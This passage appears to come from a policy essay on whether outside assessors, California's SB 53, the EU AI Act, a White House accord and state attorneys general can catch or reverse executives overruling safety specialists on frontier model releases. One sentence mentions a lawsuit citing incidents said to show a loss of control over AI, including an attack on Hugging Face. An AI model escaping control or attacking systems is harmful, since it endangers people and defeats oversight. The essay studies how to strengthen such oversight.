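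Some of the limits are reasonable, because internal messages contain personal matters and trade secrets, and a leak could help competitors or criminals. The rules on publication also improve on those METR worked under in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Mother Jones argues that an investigation can't be independent if the company has the final say over much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support much of this criticism.

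These limits matter particularly for finding overrides, because the evidence is usually in conversations and messages. Suppose an evaluator tells Apollo that a vice-president rejected her advice to stop a training run. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Their exchange would be good evidence, but it may be on Slack. Apollo could still write that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which might alert a careful reader.

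None of the four assessors is looking for cases where executives overrule specialists. Thezvi, who welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had picked good assessors, noted that none of them would check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The closest to such a check is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks. It is to include information on how test results inform release decisions, so Transluce could compare what the tests found with what executives did.

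Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge, so the same questions apply to Anthropic's evaluators. They would be a stronger check than OpenAI's if they could talk to any employee, read internal messages and publish without Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic limited them to approved staff and a single training run, they would be no better able than OpenAI's to discover that an executive had overruled a specialist.

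### What the law can reach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally, as Stelling and colleagues note. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework.

An OpenAI executive who rejects the specialists' advice would not normally violate SB 53, because the company's rules give leadership the final say. The law could apply to an override only if the company broke a promise in its framework. For example, if a framework required executives to record their reasons for rejecting a recommendation, the company could be fined if an executive recorded none. SB 53 doesn't require companies to adopt such a rule.

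It also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that carries penalties. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did this. The older Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with outside evaluators, while the newer one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI would presumably answer that the two documents together describe its practices, as the newer one states, but whether it can be fined for breaking a promise depends on which document contains that promise.

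The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which they can meet by signing a code of practice. Signatories have to give their framework to the EU's AI Office but publish only a summary. The code asks them to assign responsibility for owning, overseeing, monitoring and independently checking severe risks. It covers more of how a company organises its decisions than SB 53 does, but it doesn't set out who prevails when the person who owns a risk disagrees with the person who monitors it. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

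President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. OpenAI said its four assessors support its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed, according to ITPro. An auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for hearing objections, but the accord gives nobody the power to reverse a decision, and nobody can enforce it in court.

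The attorneys general have more power over OpenAI than SB 53 or the accord provides. The California Attorney General can meet the company's senior staff every quarter, must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and can take disputes about the memorandum to court. These rights protect the committee from executives who might want to weaken it, but they don't require the company to tell the attorney general about a disputed release. In a November lawsuit, California cites about 80 incidents that it says showed a loss of control, including the attack on Hugging Face. A court can order a company to change its conduct, though usually long after the decision that caused the harm.

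### Can outsiders judge quickly enough?

Executives can fairly object that outsiders know too little and take too long. The Hugging Face investigators were experts and still struggled to make sense of the records in six days. A director who spends a few days a month on OpenAI knows far less about a model than the people who built it. Like specialists, outsiders may also be too cautious if they expect blame for an accident.

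This is a strong objection to asking outsiders to decide whether a model is safe, but a weaker one to asking them to check how an executive dealt with a warning. To do that, they need the specialists' recommendation, the executive's answer and the power to postpone the decision. A director doesn't need to know how likely a model is to help a terrorist to notice that the reply in the K4 example didn't address the specialists' objection. Some technical knowledge helps, which is a good reason to have people like Kolter and Christiano on the committee.

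The delay caused by outside review is a problem mainly for emergency halts and reports to the police, which outsiders can review afterwards. A release, or a restart after a dangerous incident, can usually wait a few days for review.

Reviewing only the decisions where executives overrule specialists need not cause long delays. If executives make 40 release decisions a year and reject the specialists' advice in six, a committee that spent three days on each of those six would add 18 days of delay in total. Reviewing all 40 would add 120 days. But reviewing only overrides relies on executives to report them, so the committee would still need the specialists' original recommendations and an occasional random check.

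As in the objection procedure, the release could go ahead after three days unless the directors asked for more time. An executive might try to wait out the three days, but would know that the directors had read the objection.

OpenAI's committee can halt a release but may not know when it should. It could learn more from the assessors, who may find serious problems but apparently can't halt a release themselves. The committee could choose some of the assessors, have them examine how executives treat specialists' advice, and receive their reports directly. The foundation may already have the right to arrange this. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the foundation the staff and access it reasonably needs for its mission, and the foundation's board decides if they disagree about how much it needs. But most members of that board are also directors of the company.
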